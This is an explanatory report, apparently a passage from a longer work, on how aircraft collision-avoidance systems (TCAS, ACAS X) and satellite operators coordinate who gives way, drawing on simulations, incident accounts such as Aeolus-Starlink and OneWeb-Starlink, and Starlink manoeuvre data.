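Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (2006), counted 12 known incidents since the end of 2000 in which TCAS reversed its advice too late or not at all. Eight were in Europe, three in the United States and one in Japan. Most were found only through a monitoring programme set up to look for them.

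They estimated the rate from two events at one European airline, which had flown about 423,000 hours in the 14 months concerned. That gives 4.7 events per million flight hours, but with only two events, the 95% confidence range runs from 0.57 to 17. They put the chance that such an event ends in a collision at 0.46%. With 12.5 million flight hours a year over Europe, these figures imply about one collision every four years.

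The 0.46% is the least reliable number in this chain of estimates. The European analysts took the average miss distances in the known events, 4,860 feet horizontally and 223 feet vertically, and treated all misses up to those distances as equally likely. Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling* that if misses are spread evenly, the average lies in the middle of the range, so the range should be twice as large in each direction. This cuts the risk to a quarter. American radar records also contained fewer very small horizontal misses than an even spread would produce, which roughly halves the risk again. Kuchar and colleagues concluded that the European estimate was at least eight times too high.

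That correction may be too large, because the radar records covered close encounters in general. Kuchar and colleagues acknowledge that the factor of eight would shrink if the flaw tends to bring aircraft closer together vertically. This seems likely, since two aircraft descending side by side can stay at the same height until they meet.

EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) updated the estimate with French and British data from 2009. Its main estimate, for the reversal flaw and the confusing phrase together, was one collision every 7.5 years, compared with one every three years before. For the reversal flaw alone, the estimate fell from 22 collisions per billion flight hours to 7.2, or about one every ten years over Europe. EUROCONTROL thought that pilots had become more aware of the problem, but also that analysts might have searched less hard.

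EUROCONTROL mentions another calculation method that would cut its figures to a quarter. Even then, the reversal flaw would cause 1.8 collisions per billion flight hours, above the tolerable rate of one for catastrophes caused by equipment. The case for the upgrade therefore holds under either method, but the figures "every four years" and "every ten years" deserve little trust.

### What happens when one pilot disobeys

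MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded pilots' responses to climb advisories around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. Only 13% responded as promptly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved the wrong way. Some of these pilots probably saw the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need the advice. American controllers often let pilots stay apart by sight in good weather, which leads to many advisories between aircraft that would have passed safely anyway.

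European pilots did better in 2009, but EUROCONTROL found that below 13,500 feet they still followed only 55% of climb and descend advisories correctly, and in 26% of cases they did nothing or did the opposite. At higher altitudes, they followed 65% correctly and did nothing or the opposite in 14% of cases. More recently, Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cited a EUROCONTROL study in which crews responded incorrectly to more than 40% of advisories. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, which removes one point at which a pilot can fail to follow the advisory.

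Zeitlin and colleagues simulated about a million close approaches for each combination of versions to measure how disobedience affects risk. The table gives risk ratios from two of the encounter models they used, as percentages of the risk without TCAS.

| Encounter model and pilots' behaviour | Both aircraft have 7.0 | One has each version | Both have 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, both pilots comply | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
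| American, one pilot complies | 9.7% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| European, both pilots comply | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| European, one pilot complies | 23.1% | 21.7% | 20.2% |

When one pilot disobeys TCAS, a near mid-air collision becomes about four times as likely in the American model and more than ten times as likely in the European one. Even in the European model, TCAS still prevents about three-quarters of them. A shared rule that one side breaks is still far better than no rule, partly because one aircraft can create enough room by climbing.

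The versions also work together. In every row, the mixed pair is at least as safe as two aircraft with the old version. But the first airline to upgrade gets only part of the benefit. In the American model, upgrading one aircraft lowers the risk ratio by 0.3 percentage points, and upgrading the second lowers it by another 1.3 points.

These averages include many encounters that the reversal flaw does not affect. In simulations focused on the flaw, version 7.1 cut near mid-air collisions by 46%. At low altitude it cut them by only 24%, because the advisory comes 15 to 20 seconds before the aircraft are closest and TCAS has little time to detect that a pilot is disobeying it. When pilots obeyed but responded slowly, the reduction was about 10%.

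### A fix that perfect pilots would not want

Version 7.1 would be slightly more dangerous than 7.0 if pilots obeyed every advisory. Zeitlin and colleagues compared the near mid-air collisions that only 7.1 would prevent with those that only 7.1 would allow. With perfect obedience, 7.1 would prevent about one per ten trillion flight hours and allow about one per ten billion. The two risks are equal when pilots obey about 99% of advisories. As obedience falls below that, the risk of keeping 7.0 quickly rises to about seven times the risk of upgrading.

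The likely reason is that TCAS can wrongly detect that a pilot is not following its advice. Its estimate of vertical speed lags behind the aircraft's actual movement, so a pilot who has just started to climb may still appear to be descending. If TCAS then reverses its advice, the pilot has to stop one manoeuvre and begin another with only seconds left. Version 7.0 avoided some of these errors because it never checked whether its own pilot was following the advice.

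Nobody has seen 99% compliance in real traffic, so the upgrade was clearly right for human pilots. The trade-off could be different for autopilots that always fly the advisory. The best rule for agents that reliably follow it may not be the best rule when some agents don't, so a protocol's designers have to decide which group to expect.

### A new kind of program joins the old one

TCAS versions 7.0 and 7.1 are similar, but the intended successor, ACAS X, chooses its advice differently. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand over decades. For ACAS X, engineers assign penalties to outcomes such as a near mid-air collision, an alert or a reversal, and a computer works out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The aircraft carries the results as a table and looks up the action in flight. ACAS X also allows for uncertainty about where the other aircraft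 is, while TCAS uses a single best estimate.

The two programs can disagree about when to alert and what to advise, but ACAS X has to use the same coordination messages and tie-break. Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated 500,000 encounters between pairs of aircraft. They ran each encounter twice so that each aircraft had the lower address once.

| Equipment | Risk ratio | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
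| Both TCAS | 0.88% | 53% |
| One of each, TCAS has the lower address | 0.29% | 53% |
| One of each, ACAS X has the lower address | 0.37% | 53% |
| Both ACAS X | 0.33% | 28% |
| Both ACAS X, without coordination | 4.9% | 28% |

Mixing the two programs does no harm here. Both mixed pairs are safer than two aircraft with TCAS, and one is slightly safer than two with ACAS X, though it alerts pilots nearly twice as often. For a pair of aircraft, the shared protocol matters more than the quality of either program. Two aircraft with ACAS X but no coordination messages (bottom row) are more than five times as likely to have a near mid-air collision as two with TCAS and its messages.

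Asmar and Kochenderfer also found the same trade-off as in version 7.1. They added a rule that stops the aircraft with the lower address from reversing for ten seconds after it receives a conflicting message, if the other aircraft is within 200 feet vertically. This gives the other pilot's manoeuvre time to show up in the data. When both pilots obeyed, the rule reduced the risk ratio from 0.59% to 0.33%. But when the pilot of the aircraft with the higher address ignored every advisory, the rule raised the ratio from 2.5% to 2.9% by delaying a reversal that was needed. TCAS did worse in the same situation, at 5.1%.

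### A third aircraft

TCAS messages pass between pairs of aircraft. An aircraft caught between one above and one below can signal the upper one not to descend and the lower one not to climb, then fly level between them. But this combines two separate agreements, and the three aircraft do not negotiate a joint plan.

Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated three-aircraft encounters with every mix of TCAS and ACAS X. They also counted "induced" near mid-air collisions, which happen with the equipment but would not have happened without it.

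| Equipment, from lowest address to highest | Risk ratio | Induced near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, TCAS, TCAS | 8.4% | 6.5 |
| TCAS, TCAS, ACAS X | 8.2% | 11.6 |
| TCAS, ACAS X, TCAS | 7.9% | 7.0 |
| ACAS X, TCAS, TCAS | 7.8% | 5.3 |
| TCAS, ACAS X, ACAS X | 7.7% | 8.9 |
| ACAS X, TCAS, ACAS X | 7.6% | 7.8 |
| ACAS X, ACAS X, TCAS | 7.4% | 4.9 |
| ACAS X, ACAS X, ACAS X | 7.2% | 4.4 |

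With TCAS on every aircraft, the risk ratio is nearly ten times as high as for two aircraft. Each aircraft switched to ACAS X reduces the overall risk, but four of the six mixed groups cause more near mid-air collisions than either uniform group. The worst group has a single ACAS X aircraft with the highest address, which has to give way in every tie. If that aircraft had the lowest address instead, the group would cause less than half as many. Nobody assigns addresses with this in mind, so the outcome depends partly on numbers unrelated to the traffic.

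Even in the worst mixed group, the equipment induced only about one in twelve near mid-air collisions, an estimate based on the risk ratio and the simulated traffic behind it. A regulator looking at overall risk would approve every step from TCAS to ACAS X, even though an investigator of an induced case would find that equipment working as specified had made a safe encounter dangerous.

Encounters are more dangerous when one aircraft has no collision-avoidance equipment. When two aircraft with ACAS X met a third without any, they had 31 induced near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters, compared with 22 for two aircraft with TCAS. Often one equipped aircraft manoeuvred to avoid the other and moved towards the unequipped one. An advisory to fly level between two neighbours works if both move away, but an unequipped aircraft receives no message telling it to do so. The overall risk ratio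 was still lower with ACAS X (10.6%) than with TCAS (11.7%).

### Drones that turn

Some collision-avoidance systems for drones advise turns instead of climbs and descents. These turns can still conflict with TCAS, which advises only climbs and descents, because a drone near its maximum altitude may be unable to turn without losing height. If the drone turns just after TCAS has advised an airliner to descend below it, both aircraft may descend at the same time.

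Londner (2015), in *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories*, tested this with several million simulated encounters between a drone and a crewed aircraft. In the worst case, the drone ignored the advice to turn and changed its vertical speed towards the path the crewed aircraft was about to take. Londner compared the results with encounters in which the other aircraft had a transponder but no collision-avoidance equipment, where the risk ratio was 3.0% for TCAS and 1.4% for ACAS Xa, the variant of ACAS X for airliners.

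Changes in the drone's vertical speed of up to 500 feet per minute generally added no risk, but larger ones did. Timing also mattered a great deal. If the drone changed speed early, the airliner's equipment could take the change into account, and if it changed speed late, the aircraft had usually already moved clear. In encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision with TCAS in use, the drone's alert came on average only 2.7 seconds before the airliner's, compared with 7 seconds in all encounters.

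One-way coordination removed the extra risk. The airliner sent its usual "do not climb" or "do not descend" message, and the drone obeyed it but remained free to turn. The risk then stayed below the comparison level for every change in speed that Londner tried. This suggests that a drone doesn't need to carry the same equipment as an airliner or make the same kind of manoeuvre, as long as it receives and obeys the message. However, the simulated drone knew the airliner's position exactly, which a real one would not.

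AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes recent flight trials in California, under an FAA contract, of a similar system for large uncrewed aircraft, built around ACAS X. The trials focused on traffic near airports, where aircraft normally fly close together and a system that alerts too readily would be a nuisance.

### A mixed fleet with no end date

Airlines may now choose between the two systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS 7.1 from November 2022. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) cites simulations in which ACAS Xa reduced near mid-air collisions by about 20%, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. European Union law also lets airliners carry either system, FlightGlobal reports. In the United States, the FAA has issued guidance on using ACAS X but does not require it,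 according to AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade*.

By January 2026, American and European regulators had cleared the way for ACAS X in commercial airspace, and proposed American legislation would require the FAA to plan for its widespread adoption. When TCAS version 7.1 replaced 7.0, Europe set a deadline after which aircraft with the old version could not use its airspace. There is no such deadline for replacing 7.1, so airliners will probably fly with a mixture of TCAS 7.1 and ACAS X for many years.

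### Aircraft and transmitters outside the protocol

TCAS cannot detect aircraft without a working transponder, such as some gliders, and it gives no manoeuvre advice against aircraft whose transponders don't report altitude. It also gives no such advice close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal and aircraft often fly near one another on purpose.

That limit mattered on 29 January 2025, when an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but the aircraft were too low for it to advise a manoeuvre. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told investigators that ACAS Xa would not have advised one either, unless someone had lowered the limit. In a simulation, a prototype of the helicopter variant, ACAS Xr, would have warned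 the helicopter's crew of the traffic 73 seconds before the collision.

American lawmakers have focused on a simpler remedy, receivers that show pilots the positions other aircraft already broadcast. Investigators calculated that an alert based on these broadcasts could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. According to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026), negotiators agreed in principle on 17 November 2026 to require the receivers on most aircraft that must already broadcast. Congress still had to approve the agreement, and the Senate's version would require the receivers by the end of 2031.

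Equipment that isn't on an aircraft can also disturb TCAS. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National received alerts about nearby aircraft that did not exist. Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing later that month that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment near the airport. He said the FAA had earlier warned both against using the radio band they used because of the risk of interference. The TCAS protocol could not have resolved this conflict, because the testers were not flying an aircraft that could climb or descend and were bound only by the rules on who may transmit on which frequency.

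## Who should give way when no one is in charge? Satellites

Satellites have no equivalent of TCAS. When two satellites from different operators are due to pass too close, no onboard equipment determines which one moves, and no controller can give orders to both. The operators have usually decided by email and telephone. That worked while most close approaches involved debris, which can't change course. By mid-2026, about 16,000 working satellites were in orbit (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). More than 10,000 of them belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, and these satellites plan and carry out their own manoeuvres.

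### How operators find a conjunction

Many operators depend on the American military for collision warnings. The 19th Space Defense Squadron keeps a catalogue of tracked objects, and operators send it ephemerides that include their planned manoeuvres. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) describes the process.

1. The squadron's software places an imaginary volume around each object to allow for uncertainty about where it is, then moves these volumes along the predicted paths, typically for the next week.
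2. If two volumes overlap, the squadron sends the operators a message giving both objects' positions and velocities at the closest point, and how uncertain these are.
3. The operator works out the probability of a collision. Most operators act if it exceeds 1 in 10,000.
4. Before moving, the operator sends in the new path for screening, because dodging one object can bring the satellite close to another.

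In 2024 the squadron ran its screenings every eight hours. Newman and Hejduk advised operators to share a plan 16 hours before a manoeuvre, in case the plan missed one screening and had to wait for the next.

The military cycle was still eight hours in July 2026, according to SpaceX's (2026) report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American communications satellites. But some operators no longer have to wait for it. TraCSS, the civilian replacement that the US Commerce Department is building, screens every four hours and checks a proposed manoeuvre on request within seconds or minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Overview Presentation May 2026* (2026). Test users have had checks on request since May 2025. The first full version was due in early 2026, but by March the office had announced only a waiting list, according to ISS Tracker's *Office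 of Space Commerce weighing options for TraCSS user fees*. SpaceX also runs a free screening service that takes minutes.

### Two satellites that both steer themselves

Slow screening matters most when both satellites can move. Suppose a midnight screening shows that two satellites from different fleets will pass 50 metres apart at 11:00. At 04:00 one fleet's software plans to raise its satellite by 300 metres. At 05:00 the other fleet's software plans the same climb for its own. Each program checks its new path against the other satellite's old one and finds a gap of roughly 300 metres. If both satellites climb, they will again pass about 50 metres apart. The 08:00 screening can reveal this, but it leaves at most three hours to send out the results, agree on who moves and fire the thrusters again.

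The two robots in the corridor dodged to the same side, but they could see each other and try again a second later. Satellites in low orbit typically approach each other at about 10 kilometres per second.

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, describes how Starlink's software worked in 2023. About every ten minutes, each satellite recalculated its position and looked 48 hours ahead. It could change its route plan freely until 12 hours before a manoeuvre, after which only the collision-avoidance software could change the plan. The satellite carried a record of everything that would pass near its path, so it could check a new manoeuvre without contacting the ground.

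This works well against debris. It also works against satellites whose operators announce their plans early and keep to them. Under an agreement between NASA and SpaceX, NASA announces its manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and doesn't change them, and SpaceX does all the dodging. But Hejduk and colleagues, several of whom worked at SpaceX, thought the existing screening could not solve the problem if both fleets decided late. Even agreeing that one fleet always dodges would not be enough, because the other might be making a routine correction to its orbit at the same moment.

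They say a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between an American Iridium satellite and the Russian satellite Cosmos 2251, but the comparison goes too far because the Russian satellite could not have dodged. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, by Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues, notes that it was defunct. The collision does show what is at stake, since it produced about 2,000 pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres.

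### Aeolus and the missing reply

In late August 2019, American data showed that Aeolus, a European Space Agency (ESA) wind satellite, might collide with SpaceX's Starlink 44 on Monday, 2 September. ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday, 28 August, and SpaceX replied within a day that it did not plan to move its satellite (ESA, 2019). The probability of a collision was then about 1 in 50,000, according to Borowitz and colleagues.

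On Thursday evening the probability of a collision passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for moving a satellite. ESA contacted SpaceX again but got no reply. SpaceX later said a bug in its email system had kept its team from receiving the messages. By Sunday the probability had reached about 1 in 1,000, so ESA sent Aeolus commands to climb 350 metres. The satellite fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the possible collision.

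SpaceX's first reply helped, because it told ESA that the other satellite would probably stay on course. But once the risk rose, ESA couldn't tell whether SpaceX was keeping to that decision or hadn't seen the new figures. If SpaceX had also decided to move without telling ESA, the two manoeuvres could have cancelled each other out.

ESA's head of space safety, Holger Krag, said that no one was at fault and blamed the lack of traffic rules and communication protocols. Others thought ESA was making too much of it. According to SpaceNews, Iridium's chief executive, Matt Desch, said that his company moved a satellite about once a week without issuing a press release. In 2021, ESA's director of operations, Rolf Densing, still called it a close call, but said that SpaceX had since become very cooperative.

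### OneWeb asks SpaceX to switch off automatic avoidance

On 30 March 2021, the American military forecast that a newly launched satellite belonging to OneWeb, a British internet company, would pass about 60 metres from Starlink-1546 on 3 April. It put the chance of a collision at 1.3%. The OneWeb satellite was climbing through Starlink's orbits to reach its own.

A chronology that SpaceX (2021) filed with the FCC describes two phone calls on 2 April. SpaceX offered to move its satellite manually, but the companies agreed to wait for better data first. In the second call, SpaceX recommended waiting longer. OneWeb needed more time than SpaceX to plan a manoeuvre, so it decided to move its own satellite and asked SpaceX to switch off automatic avoidance on the Starlink satellite. SpaceX did so, and OneWeb moved its satellite the next day.

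OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, gave a different account to *The Wall Street Journal*. According to SpaceNews, he said that SpaceX had told OneWeb it could do nothing to avoid a collision and had therefore switched the system off. But he had earlier told *The Verge* that SpaceX disabled the system so that OneWeb could manoeuvre safely, which fits SpaceX's chronology better. SpaceX said OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied this and stood by its account.

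The companies also disagreed about whether the satellites had nearly collided, but they cited different kinds of distance. The 60 metres was a forecast made four days ahead. After OneWeb moved, the military measured a miss of 1,120 metres, and the tracking company LeoLabs measured 1,072. These measurements don't show how close the satellites would have come if neither had moved.

SpaceX's better argument is that the forecast risk had fallen below any threshold for action before OneWeb moved. SpaceX also says OneWeb admitted to a known flaw in its data, which understated the uncertainty in its satellite's position. Understating that uncertainty can exaggerate the risk by making a predicted near miss look more certain than it is. On this evidence the satellites were probably never in much danger, but OneWeb had to decide before the last data arrived.

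Switching off the Starlink satellite's avoidance system was sensible because, once OneWeb had chosen a path, the greatest remaining danger was that the Starlink would respond with a manoeuvre of its own. With the system off, OneWeb knew where the satellite would be.

### The case for right-of-way rules

With a right-of-way rule, ESA and SpaceX could have known whose satellite should move without exchanging emails. Borowitz and colleagues write that drivers, ships and aircraft all have such rules, and argue that a clear rule for satellites would also make automatic avoidance simpler to build. They tested five rules in a simulation of 5,824 working satellites over one year. The table shows how many manoeuvres each type of owner had to make.

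| Who has to move | Commercial | Civil government | Military | University and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heavier satellite | 8,592 | 849 | 306 | 0 |
| The lighter satellite | 8,023 | 1,122 | 364 | 207 |
| Military first, then civil government | 8,153 | 788 | 576 | 17 |
| Private owners before governments | 9,999 | 144 | 15 | 10 |
| The American satellite | 8,033 | 1,178 | 389 | 205 |

The choice of rule hardly changes the total number of moves, but it does change how many some owners have to make. Military satellites move 15 times under one rule and 576 times under another. Making the heavier satellite move also uses much more fuel overall, largely because older satellites have less efficient thrusters. In the Aeolus case, SpaceX would have had to move if the lighter satellite or the American one had to give way, and ESA would have had to move if government satellites had to give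 way. Each government therefore has a reason to prefer a different rule.

The simulation assumed that every satellite could manoeuvre, that every operator knew the relevant facts and that all of them obeyed. The second assumption did not hold even for the researchers, who found that databases disagreed about some satellites' masses and owners. Two operators using different databases could each conclude that the other must move. The researchers break ties with the satellites' catalogue numbers, which are unique, like the aircraft addresses that TCAS uses.

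The speakers on a 2019 panel covered by SpaceNews thought it was too early to write such rules. One of them, Steph Earle, who led the FAA's work on space traffic, thought that when two operators can both move, it is more efficient to let them decide who should.

### The Starling register

NASA and SpaceX soon needed a way to do that without phone calls. NASA's Starling mission consists of four small satellites that steer themselves. A shared launch was originally going to leave them in the middle of the Starlink fleet. A later agreement with the launch company put them somewhat higher, but they still passed close to some Starlink satellites.

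The two organisations and their partners designed a shared computer service that stores every participating satellite's planned path. It is meant to check a new path against the others and return the results in less than a minute. Newman and Hejduk describe three ways to submit a path:

- A *candidate* is a path that the operator is only considering. The service reports what it would pass close to.
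- A *candidate definitive* path becomes the satellite's official path if the check finds no serious conjunction. The operator can submit several in order of preference.
- A *definitive* path is one that the satellite will follow whatever the check finds, perhaps because it can't manoeuvre.

When the service finds a serious conjunction, it adds an entry to a register that both operators can see. The entry starts as *none*, meaning neither operator has said whether it will move. An operator who marks it *claimed* promises to send a new path that removes the danger, and the other operator should then avoid changing course. An operator can mark it *refused*, for example because its satellite has broken down or there is too little time to move it.

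With this register, ESA would have seen in 2019 that SpaceX had neither claimed nor refused the conjunction. ESA could then have claimed it and moved its own satellite, whether or not anyone at SpaceX was reading email. Newman and Hejduk consider this an advantage over a fixed rule, which determines who should move but doesn't show whether that operator has noticed the problem. The register also leaves a record that licensing authorities can check later.

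The designers first expected a central service to assign responsibility. One version would have accepted only paths that caused no serious conjunctions, so later submitters would have had to work around earlier paths. Hejduk and colleagues found that this would penalise operators who updated their predictions often. After a solar storm, even an honest correction could fail the check, and who had to spend fuel could depend on a difference of seconds between two submissions.

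They also considered a more elaborate set of rules, but it would have required operators to disclose private details of their satellites and accept the service's decisions. Even the popular rule that a satellite passing through a fleet gives way has exceptions, because large operators negotiate their own versions of it. The European Union, Japan, India and Australia are all building their own traffic centres. Newman and Hejduk think it highly unlikely that they would all adopt one set of rules, and even less likely that Russia and China would join them.

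These are good reasons not to give one service the power to command satellites, but weaker reasons to reject a default rule that applies only when two operators have no agreement. Borowitz and colleagues, who include Newman, suggest that even non-binding guidelines would give operators a starting point. The register would benefit from a default rule because it has no tie-break when two operators both leave an entry at *none* and wait.

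Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If one operator must commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours ahead and another only 12, the faster one can avoid ever moving by waiting for the slower one to give in. But the slower operator can mark the conjunction *refused* at 24 hours, and the faster one must then move or risk losing its satellite. The outcome depends on which operator is more willing to risk a collision. Dolan (2025) uses game theory to study such choices, including when to manoeuvre, among operators who don't cooperate.

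### What happened in flight

NASA reports that the design worked. Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink through the screening service, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre itself. Roger Hunter, who manages NASA's small-spacecraft programme, called it the first demonstration of a collaborative traffic system between two different types of spacecraft, according to ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms*.

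The test shows that two independently built fleets can use the register without people negotiating each manoeuvre, but it is weaker evidence about hard cases. The partners had designed the service together and wanted it to work, and they planned to practise on conjunctions far below the usual danger level while people handled any serious ones. NASA's account describes a willing operator claiming a conjunction but doesn't cover a case where two rivals both refuse. It also omits the screening times, so it doesn't show whether the service met its one-minute target.

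SpaceX built and runs the service, so operators who use it currently depend on their largest neighbour in orbit, often also their competitor, to record who agreed to move. Newman and Hejduk suggested that such a register might be kept in a neutral country or handed to the Commerce Department.

### Operators who cannot reach each other

A register helps only operators who have joined it, and some operators can't find each other's telephone numbers. In February 2026 the director of the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, Aarti Holla-Maini, said her office had stepped in twice in 14 months, according to SpaceNews' *In space traffic coordination, the biggest challenge may be coordination*. In the first case, a Chinese operator had not answered repeated messages from an American one. The UN office reached the Chinese operator, and the Chinese satellite moved.

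In the second, a Malaysian satellite that could not manoeuvre was due to pass close to a North Korean one. The UN office contacted North Korea and the North Korean satellite moved, but Holla-Maini could not be sure the message was the reason. Her office has only 21 employees, down from 25, and she doubted it could take on this work permanently.

Contact can be difficult even between friendly countries. During the conference at which Holla-Maini's speech was shown, an Italian operator was trying to find out who ran AeroCube 7, an old American satellite that could no longer manoeuvre. The operator's message went through the Aerospace Corporation's offices in Britain and Washington before reaching an employee at the conference, who did not run the satellite either. There turned out to be no danger.

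TraCSS includes a contact directory for its users, and in June 2026 it began adding accounts for foreign governments. But an operator who has not signed up may be missing from the directory.

### Starlink's 207,152 manoeuvres

SpaceX usually deals with these difficulties by moving its own satellites. In the six months to 31 May 2026, they made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or one every 76 seconds, according to SpaceX's July filing. They now move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times as strict as the usual 1 in 10,000. The ten objects they avoided most often were all other operators' satellites. One Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, accounted for 1,809 manoeuvres, about ten a day.

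When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two companies often divide responsibility by time. The other operator has the first chance to move, well before the closest approach. If it doesn't move, or not far enough, the Starlink satellite can still dodge later. SpaceX calls this "time-domain deconfliction". It suits a slow operator and a fast one, as OneWeb and SpaceX were in 2021, because neither has to guess when the other will act. Two fleets that both want to decide at the last minute would have more trouble dividing the time.

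SpaceX says that outside such agreements, other satellites moved to avoid its satellites fewer than 20 times in the six months. Different thresholds explain much of this low number, because a Starlink satellite will usually have moved long before the risk reaches the level at which most other operators would act.

In the filing, SpaceX also complains that many operators share no ephemerides or stop updating them for long periods. Some ephemeris files show impossible paths, such as a satellite in a stable circular orbit plunging into the atmosphere, and others greatly overstate their accuracy. SpaceX says Chinese and Russian operators often share neither ephemerides nor contact details.

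SpaceX gains by appearing more careful than other operators, because it asks the FCC in the same filing to make them report as it does, and it has applied to expand Starlink to 100,000 satellites. Its complaint about missing contacts is still credible, because Chinese operators have made the same complaint and the UN's two cases are consistent with it.

The most worrying example comes from *Stargaze*, SpaceX's page introducing a system that tracks other objects with the cameras on Starlink satellites. In late 2025, a Starlink was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre that cut the predicted distance to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink had manoeuvred to avoid the other satellite.

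SpaceX does not name the other operator, so unlike in the OneWeb case, there is no second account to compare. If SpaceX's account is right, faster screening would not have been enough, because the operator was not sharing ephemerides and a service that relied on them would have kept predicting a safe pass. SpaceX had to observe the satellite itself. The Starlink's manoeuvre was also safe only if the other satellite did not change course again.

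Avoidance manoeuvres can cause more manoeuvres even within one fleet. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes how a Starlink satellite that dodged another satellite in 2023 ended up closer to its neighbour in the fleet, which led to further manoeuvres. In another case, dodging one piece of debris led to 27 more manoeuvres inside Starlink, and the largest chain had 41. SpaceX can coordinate all the satellites in such a chain, but if a chain ran through several companies' fleets, each company would see only its own part.

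### Do tiny risks add up?

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, expects a Starlink satellite to collide with something eventually, despite these manoeuvres. He told Pultarova that each manoeuvre cuts the risk of a collision to about one in a million, which is negligible by itself. But Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres in total by June 2027, and might make more than a million a year by 2030.

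The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on the collision risk that remains after each manoeuvre. If that risk is p and is independent between manoeuvres, the chance of at least one collision in n manoeuvres is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk left after each manoeuvre | Chance of at least one collision in a million manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million, Lewis's figure | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million, SpaceX's threshold | 26% |
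| 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

Lewis's figure is too high for Starlink's present practice. A satellite left with a collision risk of 1 in a million after a manoeuvre would still be above SpaceX's threshold and should move again. A manoeuvre may also leave the risk far below the threshold. The figure may fit older manoeuvres better, since in 2021 Starlink satellites moved only when the risk exceeded 1 in 100,000.

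Lewis's sum also leaves out some risks. Starlink satellites don't move for conjunctions below the threshold, and many of these tiny risks can add up in the same way. The probabilities are also uncertain. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, says that changes in air drag make them highly inaccurate, and that satellites are often "dodging ghosts". If so, many manoeuvres are unnecessary, but some conjunctions that look safe may not be.

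Each collision probability assumes that the other satellite will stay on its predicted path. In the late-2025 case, SpaceX put the chance of a collision at zero until the other satellite changed course. A few unexpected maneuvers like that could matter more than a million leftover risks, and no one can calculate their probability from the predicted paths.

### If the manoeuvres stopped

In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) use a measure called the CRASH Clock to estimate the average time until a possible collision in low orbit if satellites suddenly stopped manoeuvring and operators lost control of the satellites' orientation. They divide low orbit into layers one kilometre thick and treat the objects in each layer like gas particles moving in random directions. More objects, larger objects and higher speeds shorten the time.

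The clock was at 164 days in January 2018, before companies began launching satellites by the thousand. It had fallen to 5.5 days by June 2025 and 2.5 days by 4 May 2026. If the average wait is τ days, the chance of at least one such event within t days is 1 − e^(−t/τ). A clock of 5.5 days gives a 17% chance in the first day, and a clock of 2.5 days gives 33%.

These figures depend on what counts as a possible collision. Thiele and colleagues count any two satellites that pass within 10 metres, because a modern Starlink with its solar panels is about 30 metres long and could be facing any way. Two satellites that close might still miss. With a limit of 4.8 metres, based on average satellite sizes, the clock is 23 days for June 2025 instead of 5.5, and 701 days for 2018. The time fell by a factor of about 30 with either limit, so the trend is much more certain than the number of days.

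Operators are unlikely to lose control of every satellite at once, so the clock is not a forecast. It also doesn't measure the runaway growth of debris that some scientists fear, which would take decades or centuries. But a severe solar storm can disrupt collision avoidance throughout low orbit at once, because it heats the upper atmosphere and changes the drag on every satellite there. During a three-day storm in May 2024, nearly half of all working satellites in low orbit manoeuvred to hold their height. The unpredictable drag and the many manoeuvres made it very difficult to assess collision risks during the storm and afterwards. In such conditions, the error in a satellite's predicted position can easily reach several kilometres, far more than the distances operators try to keep.

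## Is a mix of makers safer than one?

Using several makers limits the damage from a software fault, which usually affects only the agents that run the faulty software. If an airport buys half its tractors from each of two makers, half should keep working when one maker's update goes wrong. A mix doesn't protect against a solar storm, which affects every satellite in low orbit, whoever built it. Agents of unrelated design can also misread each other, as cars do when some pull right for an ambulance and others pull left, whereas a fleet from one maker behaves consistently.

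### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose a tractor has two obstacle detectors from different makers. Each misses an obstacle once in 1,000 uses, and the tractor hits something only if both miss it. If the failures are independent, meaning that one detector's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both miss once in a million uses.

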